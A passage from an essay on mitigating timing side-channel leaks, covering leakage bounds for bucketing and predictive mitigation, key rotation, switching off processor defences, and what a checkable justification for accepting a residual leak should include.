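bits. For five times and 1,048,575 replies, that is 5 × 20 = 100 bits. If the order did matter, there would be 5ⁿ possible sequences and the limit would be about 2.4 million bits, which is no use to anyone.

The bound grows very slowly. The known algorithm that Brumley and Boneh used needs half the bits of one prime, or 512 bits for a 2048-bit RSA key. The bound reaches 512 bits only after the attacker has seen about 7 × 10³⁰ replies.

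It is also conservative, because the fifth count follows from the other four, and leaving it out reduces 100 bits to 80. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved tighter bounds on the chance of guessing the key in one try, which Smith had said mutual information fails to capture. They also proved that blinding and bucketing preserve semantic security, which roughly means that encrypted messages still reveal nothing useful about their contents to an attacker with limited computing power. *An Evaluation of Bucketing* reports a later bound that is about the square root of the earlier ones, which roughly halves the number of bits.

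These results cover response times only. An attacker who can also watch the cache or the power supply is outside the proof.

### Predictive mitigation

Bucketing is hard to apply if nobody knows how long the slowest request will take. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, solved this with a program that predicts when each output should be ready and holds it until then. The program can keep the leak within any chosen limit, but it makes the system slower.

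In a simple version, the program predicts that every request will take one second. As long as this is right, the timing reveals only how many replies there were. If a request takes longer, the program doubles the prediction to two seconds, then four, and so on. If requests time out after 300 seconds, it needs at most nine doublings. The attacker learns when each doubling happened, which reveals about log₂(M + 1) bits per doubling for M requests.

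Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended this to web servers, where some kinds of request are much slower than others. Each of R types of request gets its own prediction and can miss it l times before it has to share in the delays caused by the other types. The leak in bits is at most

log₂(M + 1) × ((R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1)

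where T is the timeout in seconds. They tested it on a web page that makes 49 requests. The table applies their formula to 100,000 requests with l = 5 and T = 300.

| How the requests are grouped | Types | Limit on the leak | Effect on loading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By server | 2 | 253 bits | Almost tripled |
| By server and kind of file | 7 | 751 bits | About 30% longer |
| Each address separately | 49 | 4,937 bits | About 30% longer |

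Zhang and colleagues recommend the middle option, for which they give a limit of about 850 bits. That is less than a hundredth of a bit per request.

But a leak that is small on average can still be large for some people. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues timed how long Chrome took to load 200 popular websites. With predictive mitigation, the attacker's top three guesses included the right site 10.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 1.5 percent for random guesses. For close to 9 percent of the sites, however, the figure was still above 90 percent. Sites whose loading time fell near a point where the defence doubles its waiting time became easier to recognise than they were without the defence, and it was difficult to predict which sites these would be.

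The results don't contradict the proof. Identifying one of 200 websites takes only log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so a limit of several hundred bits doesn't guarantee that the website stays hidden. The same limit may be adequate for protecting a long key but useless for hiding a visit to a medical website.

Wei and colleagues also tested random delays. One setting reduced the attacker's average success from 56.5 to 17 percent on a graph-analysis program, but left it at 41.5 percent on the browser. Making every run last as long as the slowest would in theory close the channel, but they found the overhead tremendous for ordinary programs.

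### Changing the key

If an attack needs many measurements of one key, the defender can replace the key before the attacker has enough. The faster of the two KyberSlash attacks used 24,576 decryptions. A device that changed its key after every 1,000 decryptions would have given the attacker about 4 percent of that number for each key. Brumley and Boneh needed about two hours to find 256 bits, so a server that changed its key every half hour would have revealed roughly 64 bits before each change.

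Key rotation helps less when the leak grows only logarithmically with the number of decryptions. With five possible reply times, the bound is 100 bits for a million decryptions and still 50 bits for a thousand. A thousand keys, each used for a thousand decryptions, could therefore leak 50,000 bits in total. This is harmless if the keys are independent, but not if the server derives them all from one master secret that also affects the timing.

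Rotating secrets doesn't help when the secret can't be replaced, as with a medical record, or when the attack is faster than any practical rotation schedule. TEE.fail needs only one signature, and TONTOU can read a key in seconds once the attacker has located it.

### Who may switch protections off

The argument that a defence slows the machine too much is strongest for processor defences, some of which slow it by more than a third. On Linux, an administrator can turn off most of them at startup with a single setting, `mitigations=off`. Whether this is sensible depends on whose programs the machine runs and whose secrets it holds.

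If a laboratory computer runs only the laboratory's own simulations, anyone who can run a program on it can probably open the data directly, so a Spectre attack would gain them little. The laboratory also gets all the extra speed from leaving the leak in place and bears all the risk. Proctor and Neumann made a similar exception for military computers whose users were all cleared for everything.

On a shared cloud server, a provider that switched off the defences between customers would gain speed, but its customers would carry most of the risk and usually couldn't see the setting. GajShield, a security company, says of TONTOU that a desktop running only trusted software is at less practical risk than a server on which strangers can run code. A provider therefore can't easily justify switching off the defences between customers. A customer who runs a single program on a virtual machine can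 more reasonably switch off the defences between programs inside it.

A personal computer often falls somewhere in between, because it may have only one user, but its browser runs code from every website that user visits. Exposure can also change after the decision. The laboratory may later let visitors use its computer, and nobody may remember the setting. The same happened on a larger scale with TEEs, when people began using chips designed for guarded data centres to verify machines that strangers physically controlled.

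Engineers can also misjudge costs by considering one repair at a time. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) found that older defences against speculative attacks remained the most popular even though they gave limited protection and slowed machines severely. It warned that layers of such repairs would burden future hardware and still leave it vulnerable. An operator who compares each patch only with doing nothing may accept them all without considering whether a different processor would cost less.

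### The record of real attacks

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. Manufacturers have reported no real attacks using TONTOU or the Turin flaws.

But real attacks have happened, including those on the French embassy and the United Nations missions, and Bob Morris confirmed that a covert channel had been used. The public learned of these cases from later accounts, leaked documents and a one-word answer at a workshop, not from victims who had noticed the attacks.

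Most of the attacks would be hard to notice. Someone who records encrypted traffic leaves no trace at either end of the connection. A Spectre attack looks like an ordinary program reading its own memory, and a false attestation signed with a stolen key passes the usual checks. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM interposer can sit unnoticed on the memory module. There are exceptions, such as Brumley and Boneh's 1.4 million queries, which a server's administrator might well see in a log.

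A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that none have happened when an attack would be more likely to produce a report. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker has used a certain method once, and that a victim would detect and report it 5 percent of the time. The lack of a report lowers the estimate only to about 19 percent. Now suppose the 20 percent estimate is for an attacker having used the method against 100 separate victims, each with the same 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that none would report it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so the lack of reports lowers the estimate to about 0.15 percent.

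The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence against widespread use but very weak evidence against a few targeted attacks. Most criminals probably don't use side channels because phishing and ordinary malware are easier. That is less reassuring for systems that have closed those easier routes, and these systems often hold the most valuable secrets. Some blockchain projects had also argued that attacks on TEEs needed expensive equipment and laboratory conditions, but Chuang and colleagues later carried one out for under $1,000.

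### What a good justification contains

Critics can fairly call mitigation an excuse if engineers use the term for a decision to do nothing. A justification for leaving a leak in place should include enough detail for someone else to check it.

- It names the observables. "Resistant to side channels" is too vague to test, while "reply times, as measured over the network" isn't.
- It gives the residual leak as a measurement or a proven limit, along with the number of observations it applies to.
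- It says what the secret is worth and how long it has to stay secret, which the Orange Book's rates left out.
- It says what would reopen the decision, such as a cheaper attack, a new kind of user or a working exploit.

In their case for predictive mitigation, Zhang and colleagues identify the time each reply leaves the server as what an attacker can observe. They also give a formula for the leak and measure the overhead of the mitigation. They don't name a particular secret or its lifetime, or say what would justify reconsidering the decision to accept the leak.

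Suppose an operator runs a server that handles only one type of request, using a 2048-bit RSA key. With the same timeout, the formula limits the leak to about 153 bits after 100,000 requests, far fewer than the 512 that the known algorithm needs. The operator could decide to replace the key at that point, and to review the decision if someone publishes an algorithm that needs fewer bits or finds a leak through something other than reply times.

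OpenSSL (2022) published a much weaker justification when it declined to change its code after a report of possible Spectre leaks. It knew of no exploits but thought some of the leaks were plausibly exploitable. It said that the attacks were outside its policy, that even experts would struggle to recognise the vulnerable code, and that repairs would make the library harder to maintain. It had no automated way to find such leaks and expected that any such tool would miss variations. It also considered the hardware to be at fault and noted that some compilers offered partial protection.

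These are real difficulties, and the decision may have been right. But the statement doesn't identify the affected functions, estimate how much they leak or explain what an attacker would have to observe. It also omits which keys are at risk and how long people use them. According to the statement, the attacks matter most for code running in enclaves (a kind of TEE), but it gives those users only the general compiler options. It leaves open adding automated checks later, but sets no condition for reconsidering the repairs. Even a list of the affected functions and a promise to look again if someone extracted a key would have let the most exposed users judge whether to wait, change compilers or use another library.
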